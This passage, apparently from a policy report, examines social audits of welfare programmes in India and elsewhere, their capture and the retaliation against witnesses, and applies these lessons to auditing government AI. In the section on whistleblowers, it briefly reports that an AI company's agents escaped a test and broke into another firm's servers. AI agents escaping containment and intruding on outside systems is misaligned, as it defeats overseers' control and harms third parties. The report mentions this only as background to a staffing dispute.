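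A plausible explanation is that officials in Bihar had opened worksites partly because they could pad the wage rolls. Without that profit, running a worksite was just extra work for them. A housing grant doesn't depend on a local official's willingness in the same way, so a smaller kickback left the family better off. The loss of work may have been smaller in the rest of Bihar, because the researchers planned their survey for 19 blocks where the audits had followed the random draw fairly closely and recorded work had fallen sharply.

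Fraud can also fall without harming workers. Rohini Pande's *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2016) describes an earlier experiment with the same employment programme in Bihar. The state began sending money electronically, cut out some administrative tiers and paid against documented expenses instead of forecasts. Officials claimed fewer hours, but a household survey found no change in the work people did or the wages they received.

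Officials who use software could easily reduce one problem by making another worse. If an audit embarrasses them over pensions paid to dead people, they can set the software to accept looser matches, which would wrongly flag more living people as dead. An audit that counted only the money saved would record this as a success.

### Community monitoring in Uganda's clinics

Two trials in Uganda measured whether a service improved rather than whether money went missing. In the earlier one, published by Björkman and Svensson in 2009, residents met to discuss patients' rights and the performance of their local clinic. They then met the staff and agreed a joint plan for what needed to change, who would do it and by when. The meetings took only a few afternoons, but Björkman and Svensson reported that more children were immunised, infants weighed more and far fewer children under five died.

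*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports on a larger trial modelled on this one about ten years later. It covered 7,288 households and 187 health centres in 16 districts. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved a little. However, eight and twenty months after the meetings, the trial found no significant overall effect on how often people used the clinics, on child deaths or on other measures of health. Residents also did not do much more to monitor health workers or put pressure on them. The small improvements in treatment seem to have come from staff responding directly to the programme.

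The paper's explanation for the different results is that Ugandan health care had improved in the meantime, leaving less for such meetings to fix. In the least developed areas of its sample, where child mortality had been highest, the programme did reduce child deaths. This supports the explanation, though results for part of a sample are weaker evidence than results for the whole.

Neither trial was a social audit in the Indian sense, because residents did not check records of individual payments and no law obliged the clinics to answer them. The trials are better evidence of what information and meetings can achieve on their own, which seems to vary a great deal. Afridi and Iversen mention a similar programme in schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, which had no effect on teachers' effort or children's learning. They suggest that patients may recognise bad health care more easily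 than parents recognise bad teaching.

### Penalties, frequency and official backing

Wong summarises earlier research which found that audits work better when auditors are independent, faults have consequences and audits are frequent. The faults found by Andhra Pradesh's audits mostly had no consequences. Afridi and Iversen compare them with the first Ugandan trial, in which staff and residents agreed on tasks and dates, and recommend a process with deadlines and prompt punishment. The 2026 draft rules would set deadlines, but punishment would still depend on the state.

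Public embarrassment may be enough to deter some officials. Most labour faults in Andhra Pradesh were attributed to field assistants, contract workers who usually live in the village and must face their neighbours after a hearing. Senior officials usually live elsewhere and may soon move on. The increase in materials complaints came mainly from blocks where the chief officer changed more often than usual, which Afridi and Iversen think may be a sign of political interference.

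Wong recommends that an audit unit that can't audit everyone tell officials in advance who is next. Suppose officials behave honestly only if they are at least 80 per cent sure of an audit, and the unit can audit half of them. If it keeps its choices secret, every official sees a 50 per cent risk and nobody is deterred, but if it announces them, the half who know they are next will behave honestly.

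Let D(p) be the amount of theft deterred when officials believe the chance of an audit is p, and let q be the share of councils that the unit can audit. The unit deters D(q) per council if it keeps its choice of councils secret, and an average of q × D(1) + (1 − q) × D(0) if it announces the choice. Announcing deters more theft if most of the deterrence comes as an audit gets close to certain.

Wong estimates that announcing audits in advance in Jharkhand would have reduced theft by $35 million compared with keeping officials guessing, or 16 per cent of the programme's average annual spending, without increasing the audit budget. This figure comes from a model and would be too high if part of the fall in wages reflected lost work rather than less theft. Announcing audits would also be the wrong policy where even a small risk of an audit frightens officials. Indian law already entitles every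 village council to two audits a year, so the choice of whether to announce them arises only where the audit unit can't carry them all out, as in Bihar.

Official backing means more than a minister's support. Andhra Pradesh's political leaders were strongly committed to the audits, but its rural development department still could not discipline many of the people the audits implicated. The chief block officers worked for another department, and the village postmasters, who paid out wages, worked for the national postal service. Only the body that had recruited an official could punish him, so the department could do little more than write a letter. Aiyar and Mehta consider this the most important reason for the lack of action.

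The political scientist Devesh Kapur, in a comment published with Afridi and Iversen's paper, is more sceptical of social audits. He points out that Taiwan and South Korea ran reasonably effective anti-poverty programmes without them because their ordinary administration worked. He thinks India uses the audits to get around a weak administration, and that they might even prolong its weakness. The recovery figures partly support his argument, since villagers and auditors can find faults without a competent administration but need one to correct them. Still, a state with a weak administration would not necessarily do better without the audits, because officials could then more easily deny that the faults exist.

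None of these studies tested an audit of AI, and most of the Indian and Indonesian evidence is about deliberate theft. An official who steals has a reason to hide it, but a wrongful flag often benefits nobody, so officials may be more willing to correct one once they see it. A department under pressure to save money might be less willing. Penalties will not prevent unintended mistakes, but they could make officials more careful about choosing cut-offs and answering complaints. If another department or a private company runs the software, the officials at the hearing may have no more power over it than Andhra Pradesh's rural development department had over the postmasters.

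## How are audits captured by the bodies they examine?

A social audit can follow every rule and still find nothing if the people it examines control it. Capture can be open, as when a politician stops an audit, but it is often hard to distinguish from ordinary neglect. Suppose officials at the block office that cancelled Kamla's work card want to avoid questions about its matching software. Without bribing anyone, they could lend the audit team a jeep and choose which villages it visits, or withhold the card register until the morning of the meeting.

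### Late money and empty posts

India's audit units rely on funding from the ministry whose programme they audit. Kidambi, the former audit director, writes in BehanBox that in some years units did not receive a single instalment. Throughout her time as director, she sent the ministry written complaints about the delays, and it never replied. When the money doesn't arrive, a unit has to turn to the state government, whose officials it is auditing. Some states stopped recruiting auditors because they couldn't be sure of paying them.

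Kidambi thinks a newer payment system has made matters worse. The central government now requires the units to use an accounting platform that releases money only as they spend it, so they can no longer give village auditors an advance. The auditors pay their own costs and wait three months or more to get the money back. Many come from labourers' households and can't afford this, so they may rely on the implementing agency for meals and transport. The platform's stated purpose is efficiency and transparency, and probably nobody designed it to weaken the audits.

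The best official evidence comes from Assam, in north-eastern India. *Audit Report on Local Bodies for the period ended March 2024* (2026), by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has a chapter on the state's social audit unit. The unit's legal registration was invalid for almost five years from December 2019 because its governing body did not meet often enough, according to India Today NE's *CAG flags five-year lapse in registration, 43% staff shortage*. Of the unit's posts, 43 per cent were vacant, and it was still waiting for a staffing policy proposed in August 2017. The state had recovered less than 4 per cent of the money that its social audits found misappropriated.

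The Sentinel's *Recasting the social audit in Assam’s panchayats* adds that the governing body did not meet for four years, so nobody approved the unit's budgets. Villages discussed their audit reports, but nobody organised the block and district hearings that should have followed. A second CAG report, on Assam's whole employment programme, found that the unit missed its target of two audits a year per village council in all but one year between 2019 and 2024. The shortfall ranged from 3 to 80 per cent.

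The state's Chief Secretary, the most senior civil servant in the administration under audit, headed the unit's governing body and could presumably have called a meeting. An administration has little reason to fix a unit that exposes its faults, though the findings do not prove that anyone wanted this one to fail. The 2026 draft rules would make an officer of the national audit office the chair, which should help if the governing body meets.

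The ministry can also reward a state for finding nothing. Kidambi cites the ministry's figures for 2025–26, which show that audit units reported 337,773 cases of financial misappropriation in Tamil Nadu and 264,546 in Andhra Pradesh, but only 93 in Gujarat and 496 in Assam. The states differ in size and in how much work they provide, but that can hardly explain why Tamil Nadu reported more than three thousand times as many cases as Gujarat. She believes many low-reporting states held no proper audits or let local politicians compromise them.

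According to Kidambi, the ministry has withheld or delayed money for states whose audits reported many findings, while states run by the national ruling party reported little and received their funds with few conditions. She ran one of the audit units that reported many findings, so she is not a neutral witness. If she is right, though, a state that audits honestly puts its workers' wages at risk.

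Siasat's *No new anti-graft measures in VB-G RAM G* reported that LibTech India, a group of academics and activists who study the programme, said governments had "routinely under-funded and weakened" the audits. In The Quint's *VB-GRAM G*, two staff members of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the digital tools in the 2025 Act will not supply the missing money or staff.

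### An auditor the plant can dismiss

Even a well-funded auditor may distort her findings if the body under audit chose her and can replace her. The best test of this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit, and most of them hire and pay the auditor themselves. On paper, auditors could lose their licences for false reports and could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants and auditors said that a report cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors were presumably making up the measurements.

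Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
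- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new arrangement were 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. The plants under the new arrangement then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard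 deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

The repeat visits would make systematic lying risky. If each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of being checked, an audit team that fakes one reading at each of fifteen plants, the legal maximum, has about a 3.5 per cent chance (0.8¹⁵) of escaping every check. A team that fakes only one reading all year would still have an 80 per cent chance of escaping.

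Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. A government that only assigned auditors at random should not expect the same results.

Indian social audits already have some of this independence, because the audit unit picks the team and the village council cannot dismiss it. The unit could also send a second team to a random fifth of the households the first team visited. That would be a weaker check than repeating a pollution reading, since a frightened worker may give both teams the same false answer.

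### A company that decides whether it needs an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, lets employers who use hiring software choose the auditor, much as Gujarat's ordinary scheme did. It also lets them judge whether the law applies. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use certain automated tools unless the tool has been audited for bias and the employer has given the required notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, and notes that it covers city agencies as well as private employers.

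The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. Dividing the women's rate of 0.4 by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

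The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, the tool's output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. An employer whose software ranks 5,000 applicants might say its recruiters give the ranking no more weight than a cover letter, and outsiders could not easily disprove this.

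Few audits have appeared. *Null Compliance* found 13 audit reports. A missing report is hard to interpret, because the employer may be breaking the law or may have decided that the law does not apply. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software at over 98 per cent. Not all of that software falls under the law, and not every company hires in New York, so the gap overstates evasion, perhaps by a lot.

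The audits that did appear were often reassuring because data were missing. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced four of them. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women would be 49 out of 140, or 0.35, and the ratio would fall to 0.7. Most of the published audits showed no breach of the four-fifths rule of thumb, but Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could be in breach when such applicants were included.

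New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, which covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency also had trouble spotting violations by employers who did not disclose that they used AI. Complaints are unlikely to reveal these violations, because rejected applicants may not know that AI was used.

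Enforcement may now improve. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the city still relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, as City & State (2026) noted in August.

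### Whoever runs the room

The people under audit can also try to control the meeting where auditors present their findings. A contractor who employs half the village in the lean season doesn't have to threaten anyone, because his workers know they might lose that work if they complain about the cement bill. Kidambi writes that local elites in many areas try to influence or intimidate auditors and participants, and that some officials stay away from the hearings.

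In one case, she says, a minister's brother had an auditor bundled into a jeep and told him to abandon the audit and leave. The auditor secretly dialled her number, and she heard the threats. She told the head of the district administration that she would report an abduction to the police. He told the minister this and warned that it would look bad for the government, and the auditor went back to the village. The auditor's rescue depended on a well-connected director and a district official willing to act.

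Most of the evidence on elite control comes from people who ran audits. Numbers are harder to interpret. So few complainants in the Andhra Pradesh survey may have spoken at the village meeting because they feared powerful neighbours, or because they had already complained in private during home visits. The main remedies so far are to recruit auditors from outside the village and to hold a further hearing at block level, where a village contractor has less influence. Block-level hearings can easily disappear, as Assam's experience shows.

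Officials can also control a meeting by choosing whom to invite. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software to score the risk of child maltreatment in families reported to its child-welfare hotline. The county says that community engagement has been a priority and that it held six meetings about the project. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) checked whom the county counted as outside stakeholders. An evaluation of the project lists agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families whom the software scores do not appear as participants in any document that Pandey and Saxena read.

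### What gets written down

In India, the simplest way for officials to control the record is to withhold it. Kidambi says officials learned early on to hide papers and claim they had lost them, or to keep the audit team waiting until it gave up. The head of Andhra Pradesh's rural development department responded with an order to suspend anyone who failed to produce records within 48 hours of the team's arrival. Officials immediately produced far more records, though Kidambi adds that such orders work only when someone follows up on them.

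Digital systems create a subtler form of control. LibTech India says that officials often treated work missing from the programme's database as if nobody had done it. It also warns that even well-meaning officials may exclude workers to make dashboard figures look better. A false entry can then override true testimony, the opposite of what happened at Kot Kirana in 1994. A former rural development minister complained in 2023 that the audits, too, had turned into "formats and data", with too little public participation.

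Pandey and Saxena argue that this is a general pattern. An agency has to record public input in categories it can count and file, and it usually sets them before anyone speaks. It can easily file a request for better data security, but it has no category for a demand to scrap the system, so it leaves the demand out or records it as one more opinion. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and say it can happen even when every official acts in good faith.

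They tested the idea on 22 documents about three American systems, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and, for each system, one document written by a community group. Both researchers coded every document, noting who spoke, how the text described their input, and what people had said elsewhere that the official version left out. In Allegheny, the record of the meetings covers whether the software would collect new data about families. It does not show anyone considering whether a family's poverty should count towards its risk score at all, although affected families had objected to this in separate research.

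Detroit's police added facial recognition to their camera network in 2017, under a contract signed without public input or the city council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on its Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. One council member replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as a preference that other concerns could outweigh. In 2021 the city began requiring a public hearing and a vote before acquiring new surveillance technology, but an exception for "exigent circumstances" lets the police decide what counts as an emergency.

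Oakland, California, did better at avoiding capture. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission, and only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions. The law allowed for a binding refusal before any particular proposal came up, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and the police had to report on it every year. Residents won these powers by campaigning against an earlier surveillance project.

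But Oakland only partly avoided this problem. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it requested. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue those documents. Despite its strong law, Oakland faced the same lack of documents and staff that Kidambi describes in India.

A study of documents can prove less than Pandey and Saxena sometimes suggest. Allegheny's papers can show that nobody recorded a parent's objection, but they can't show that no parent attended or that no official changed the software after a private conversation. Pandey and Saxena relied on a local radio station's report of the Detroit meeting, which may have left out some of the council's reasoning. And a council that hears a demand and votes against it has not filtered it out of the record, even if its reasons are poor.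 All three cases come from American places with organised opposition. They support the argument that the trap exists but don't show how common it is.

A social audit has some protection, because the statement "I am alive" fits easily into an official form and the person making it is standing in the room. Kamla's claim that her card was not a duplicate would fit too. But if her village asked the state to stop cancelling cards by software altogether, there might be no place for that request on the team's form. Pandey and Saxena recommend requiring agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy a system. An audit unit could easily do this by attaching them to its findings word for word.

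### What changes when a vendor holds the evidence

Even if officials hid a padded cement bill, a villager could still walk to the culvert and check the work. With AI, a private vendor may have the only copy of the decision logs and employ the only people who can interpret them. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which New York's auditors described trouble getting the data they needed. A vendor can also change its software after the audit, so the version that wrongly cancelled Kamla's card may no longer exist by the time the block hearing discusses it.

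The government's lack of expertise makes this worse. New York's enforcement agency was supposed to consult the city's technology office when it judged possible violations, but did not. An agency that cannot assess a product has to accept the vendor's account, and may then repeat it to the public in good faith.

Still, outsiders can examine government software if they have the authority and the staff. The CAG report that criticised Assam's village audits also contains an audit of the state's financial management software. The auditors found that the software often did not enforce the checks in its specifications, and that nobody had properly linked user accounts to employees. The project's own reviews had failed to get these faults fixed before launch. People outside the vendor evidently had the expertise to examine this conventional payment software, though a risk score would be harder to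 examine.

AI could also skew the choice of where to audit. Suppose a state's audit unit adopted software like the ministry's portal for risk-based internal audits and trained it on past findings. Going by Kidambi's figures, the software would predict rampant fraud in Tamil Nadu and almost none in Gujarat. It would send auditors back to places where earlier audits had worked and away from places where they had failed. Random selection avoids this, and officials can't influence it by keeping their past findings low.

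### Working with the agency

Some critics conclude that communities should keep their distance from agencies. Pandey and Saxena warn that an agency can use the fact that it consulted people to present their opposition as consent. Taking part also burdens people with little time or money to spare. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted", and the facial recognition contract was still in force.

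Auditors also have good reason to cooperate with agencies. Only the agency can restore Kamla's card. Andhra Pradesh's audits worked as well as they did partly because the state government set up the audit unit and a senior official threatened to suspend people who withheld records. Duflo and colleagues needed Gujarat's regulator to impose new terms on the plants. An agency's own staff may also know the software's faults better than anyone. Pandey and Saxena cite research on Allegheny County which found that relying on the score alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. Caseworkers reduced the gap to 9 per cent by using their own judgment.

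The evidence favours working with an agency to get records, understand errors and correct them, as long as the agency can't choose or pay the auditors, decide what they examine or edit what people said. Those terms need to be in law before the first disagreement, because an agency has little reason to agree to them once it knows what an audit might find. A community without such a law may still be better off taking part than staying away, but it should keep its own record of the audit meeting.

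## What happens to people who testify or ask for records?

If Kamla tells the village meeting that the block office wrongly cancelled her work card, she will still depend on that office the next time she needs work. The auditor who wrote down her complaint lives elsewhere, but a contractor's men may stop him on the road. A clerk who explains how the matching software went wrong could lose his job. A researcher who tests the software from outside could find her account closed or receive a letter from the vendor's lawyers.

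### Residents and auditors

Most of the evidence on violence concerns people who asked for records rather than people who testified at audits. Nikhil Dey told the AI Now Institute that more than a hundred people in India had lost their lives over right to information (RTI) requests. His figure is consistent with the Hall of Shame, a running online list kept by the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, a non-profit in Delhi. According to The Week's *RTI Act at 20* (2025), the list had reached at least 107 killings and seven suicides by October 2025.

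CHRI relies on press reports because there are no official statistics. The News Minute explains that the list draws on English-language online media, so it probably misses attacks that only local papers covered. It may also include deaths unrelated to a request. In October 2026, Outlook India's *Who Was Rakhini Mipi* (2026) profiled a soldier found dead in Arunachal Pradesh who had challenged alleged irregularities in public projects. News of such a death often appears before investigators have established its cause or any link to the person's activism.

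A smaller count gives more detail on what the victims had asked about. Pande (2015), in *Dying for information*, found 235 cases of reprisal between 2007 and 2014 in 438 newspaper reports. There were 50 deaths (three of them suicides), 84 assaults and 101 cases of harassment. In 74 cases, including 16 of the deaths, the person had asked about problems in development or welfare programmes, such as unpaid wages in the employment programme, stolen pensions and diverted food rations. Social audits examine much the same subjects.

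Indians file millions of information requests a year, so the average risk to a requester is tiny. It is much higher for someone who threatens a powerful person's income. Satish Shetty, who exposed land scams near Pune, asked for protection in November 2009 and named the people he feared. Masked men on a motorbike killed him seven weeks later. India's Central Bureau of Investigation closed the case twice for lack of evidence. Another activist, Jha, had asked a city government near Mumbai about several construction projects. Scroll.in reports that police recorded his death as an accident and admitted it was murder only after his family insisted on a post-mortem.

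Social audits have also led to violence. In May 2008, attackers killed Lalit Mehta, an activist in the state of Jharkhand, while he was helping to organise a social audit of the employment programme. The auditor whom a minister's brother abducted survived. Nobody seems to have published a count of attacks on auditors and witnesses comparable to CHRI's list.

Attackers have had little reason to fear the courts. Pande found that police had registered a case in 106 of the 235 incidents, and found reports of further legal action in only 16. In Maharashtra, the state with the most attacks, The Wire reported at least 16 killings, 36 assaults and 41 cases of threats or harassment, with no convictions. Two journalists who examined 13 of the Maharashtra killings for CHRI told The Week that investigators had steered attention away from the victims' requests in every case, often by blaming a domestic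 dispute. According to Human Rights Watch's *India* (2015), politicians pressure police not to investigate.

Refused work and lost benefits are harder to document. Pande's examples of harassment include threats, ransacked property, false criminal charges, suspension from a job and ostracism, but not a refused place on a worksite or a stopped pension. An official who wants to punish a labourer can say that no worksite is open this month, or ask her for another document. She may suspect the reason but can seldom prove it, so the lack of figures is weak evidence that such retaliation is rare.

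### Officials and company staff

People who work with the software could tell auditors the most about it, but whistleblower laws protect them unevenly. India's Parliament passed a Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014 that would let anyone, including an official, report corruption or wilful misuse of power by public servants. Pande noted in 2015 that the Act had yet to be implemented, and the government appears never to have brought it into force. Even in force, it would cover software errors poorly, because misuse of power counts only if it causes the government a loss or brings someone a wrongful gain, and wrongly stopping a widow's pension saves the government money.

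The Ministry of Rural Development issued a narrower instruction in 2013, after three deaths in Bihar linked to information requests. It told states to promptly prosecute anyone who used force or intimidation against complainants in the employment programme, and to give the complainants adequate security. But the ministry never publicised the instruction, and the 2005 employment law whose procedures included it has now lapsed.

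The European Union offers more protection through its 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, including contractors and volunteers. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to breaches of the Act itself. If a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. The directive does not cover a claimant who discovers a fault because the software stopped her pension.

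The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, while most private-sector protections apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. The vendor's staff may have more protection if federal money pays for the software, because a separate law protects employees of federal contractors and grantees who report gross mismanagement or illegality connected with the contract or grant.

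California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects only warnings about catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI workers, and a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, whistleblower advocates who worry mainly about dangerous AI models, support both proposals, which were still pending when they wrote in August 2026. A caseworker who finds 990 wrongly stopped pensions might struggle to show a danger to public safety, even under the broader standard.

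A dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

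Three safety team members fired by OpenAI tie their dismissal to their safety work, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though he said communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

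OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not publish the details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with an outside safety researcher. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

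Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking, because people who value privacy use them too. The two accounts of Korbak's dismissal may also overlap. If he told METR something without clearance, OpenAI could consider that a breach of its rules even if he thought it was part of his job. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a fireable offence.

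Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about talking to auditors. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing, though he is hardly neutral, since he helps AI whistleblowers speak out. An audit of government software would be similarly vulnerable if it depended on one engineer to explain the logs. A written agreement could help by listing in advance what the engineer may tell the auditors, so that nobody has to guess what would count as a breach.

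### Outside researchers

Outside researchers usually risk their access or their money, not their safety. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising with data from volunteers, saying their method broke its privacy rules. AI companies can also disable the accounts of people who test their models, because the companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that a good test requires. A researcher who tries to make a benefits assistant give wrong answers may look much like someone trying to abuse it.

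People who never work directly with a model can also face legal pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Encode, a three-person policy non-profit that had worked on SB 53, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in a lawsuit involving OpenAI. Even if a company's legal demands are justified, a group that small may have to drop its other work to answer them.

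In 2024, the researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a "safe harbour" to people who test their systems in good faith and follow accepted rules for protecting privacy and disclosing flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these testers and not to close their accounts for the testing, with some independent check on who qualifies for the account protection. The promises would be voluntary and would not bind prosecutors or other companies.

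A researcher testing a public service would need the agency's written authorisation as well as the vendor's promise, because submitting invented pension claims to see which ones the software rejects could look like attempted fraud against the government. Preferably, the agency would also provide a copy of the system that cannot pay or refuse real people.

### How fear distorts an audit

Suppose software wrongly stops 20 pensions in one block and 40 in another. In the first block, 80 per cent of the victims complain. In the second, the clerk who controls the pensions also receives the complaints, and only 20 per cent of the victims dare to complain. The auditors hear 16 complaints from the first block and eight from the second, so they conclude that the second block has half as many errors as the first, although it actually has twice as many.

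The number of complaints is the number of errors multiplied by the share of victims who complain. Auditors who see only the complaints cannot tell whether a block has few errors or many people who are afraid to complain. The vendor could make the same mistake, without meaning to mislead anyone, by reporting a low error rate because few people have appealed.

India's new grievance system could leave this problem in place. A complaint about the block office may go to a complaint officer who works there. A complaint unresolved after seven days must go to a higher authority, according to Business Standard's *VB-G RAM G rules* (2026), and workers can also file by post, telephone or online. These routes help only if the local official cannot see who complained or has no power over that person's work.

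People who have already lost a benefit may be less afraid to testify. Kamla has no card left for anyone to cancel, while a neighbour who pays a bribe to keep hers has a strong reason to stay silent. Audits would therefore tend to collect more testimony about complete exclusion than about bribes, short payments and delays. But Kamla still has something to lose if her family gets food rations or a pension through the same officials.

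An audit unit could measure this silence without asking anyone to admit to it. An auditor asks each person whether she has ever kept quiet about a problem because she feared an official. Before answering, the person tosses a coin where the auditor cannot see it. She says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so the auditor cannot tell from a yes whether she kept quiet. If p is the share of people who kept quiet, the expected share of yes answers is ½ + p/2. If 60 per cent of 300 people say yes, the estimate for p is 20 per cent.

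The coin makes the estimate much less precise. With 300 people, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the method suits a district better than a village. People also have to trust the coin, and the method cannot get anybody's pension back. Still, the unit could use it to find places where a quiet meeting is a bad sign.

### Could a risk score punish a witness?

There appears to be no documented case of a government using an AI risk score to punish someone who testified, but it could happen. An official could enter a false tip about a witness to raise her score. He could also choose her from a long list of people with high scores and leave the others alone. Either way, he could tell her that the computer had picked her.

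Complainants could even be punished without anyone intending it. Suppose officials used to investigate complainants more often than other people, and so found more small errors in their papers. Software trained on those cases could treat a complaint as a sign of fraud, and complainants would then go on being punished after those officials had retired.

One witness could hardly ever prove retaliation, but a comparison of many witnesses might. Suppose 400 people testify in a district, and 5 per cent of similar people who did not testify face a fraud check in the next six months. About 20 of the witnesses should face one too. If 40 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The two groups must also be similar in whether the software had already flagged them, because people with disputed cases are more likely both to testify and to face another check. Somebody outside the department would need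 to make the comparison, because the department could use a list of witnesses to retaliate against them.

### Which protections work?

Speaking as a group spreads the risk, since an official cannot easily cancel thirty cards in one week unnoticed. The five Dalit families at Jawaja spoke about the same secretary and got their money back. Pande found that 42 of the 47 people who died in attacks belonged to no civil society organisation or political party. This does not show whether membership protects people, because most people who ask for information probably belong to none either.

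The 2026 draft rules require auditors from other villages, who have less to fear from the local contractor. No study seems to have tested whether this makes witnesses safer. Witnesses remain in the village after the auditors leave, so the unit could at least have someone return a month after the hearing to ask whether they have faced retaliation.

A sealed statement lets a witness give evidence to the auditors without her name being attached to it at the meeting. The Andhra Pradesh survey gives some indirect support for this approach, since far more people raised complaints than spoke at a meeting. But sealing her name does little good if the facts identify her, as they may in a village with only three wrongful flags.

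A freeze would stop officials from cancelling a witness's benefits for, say, six months after she testifies unless someone outside their office approves. Like the EU's rule on the burden of proof, it would require officials to justify their action before she had to prove their motive. A freeze has not been properly tested in social audits. It would work better for pensions than for employment, where officials can hurt a witness by doing nothing. Without the option of outside approval, dishonest claimants could testify just to gain six months of protection.

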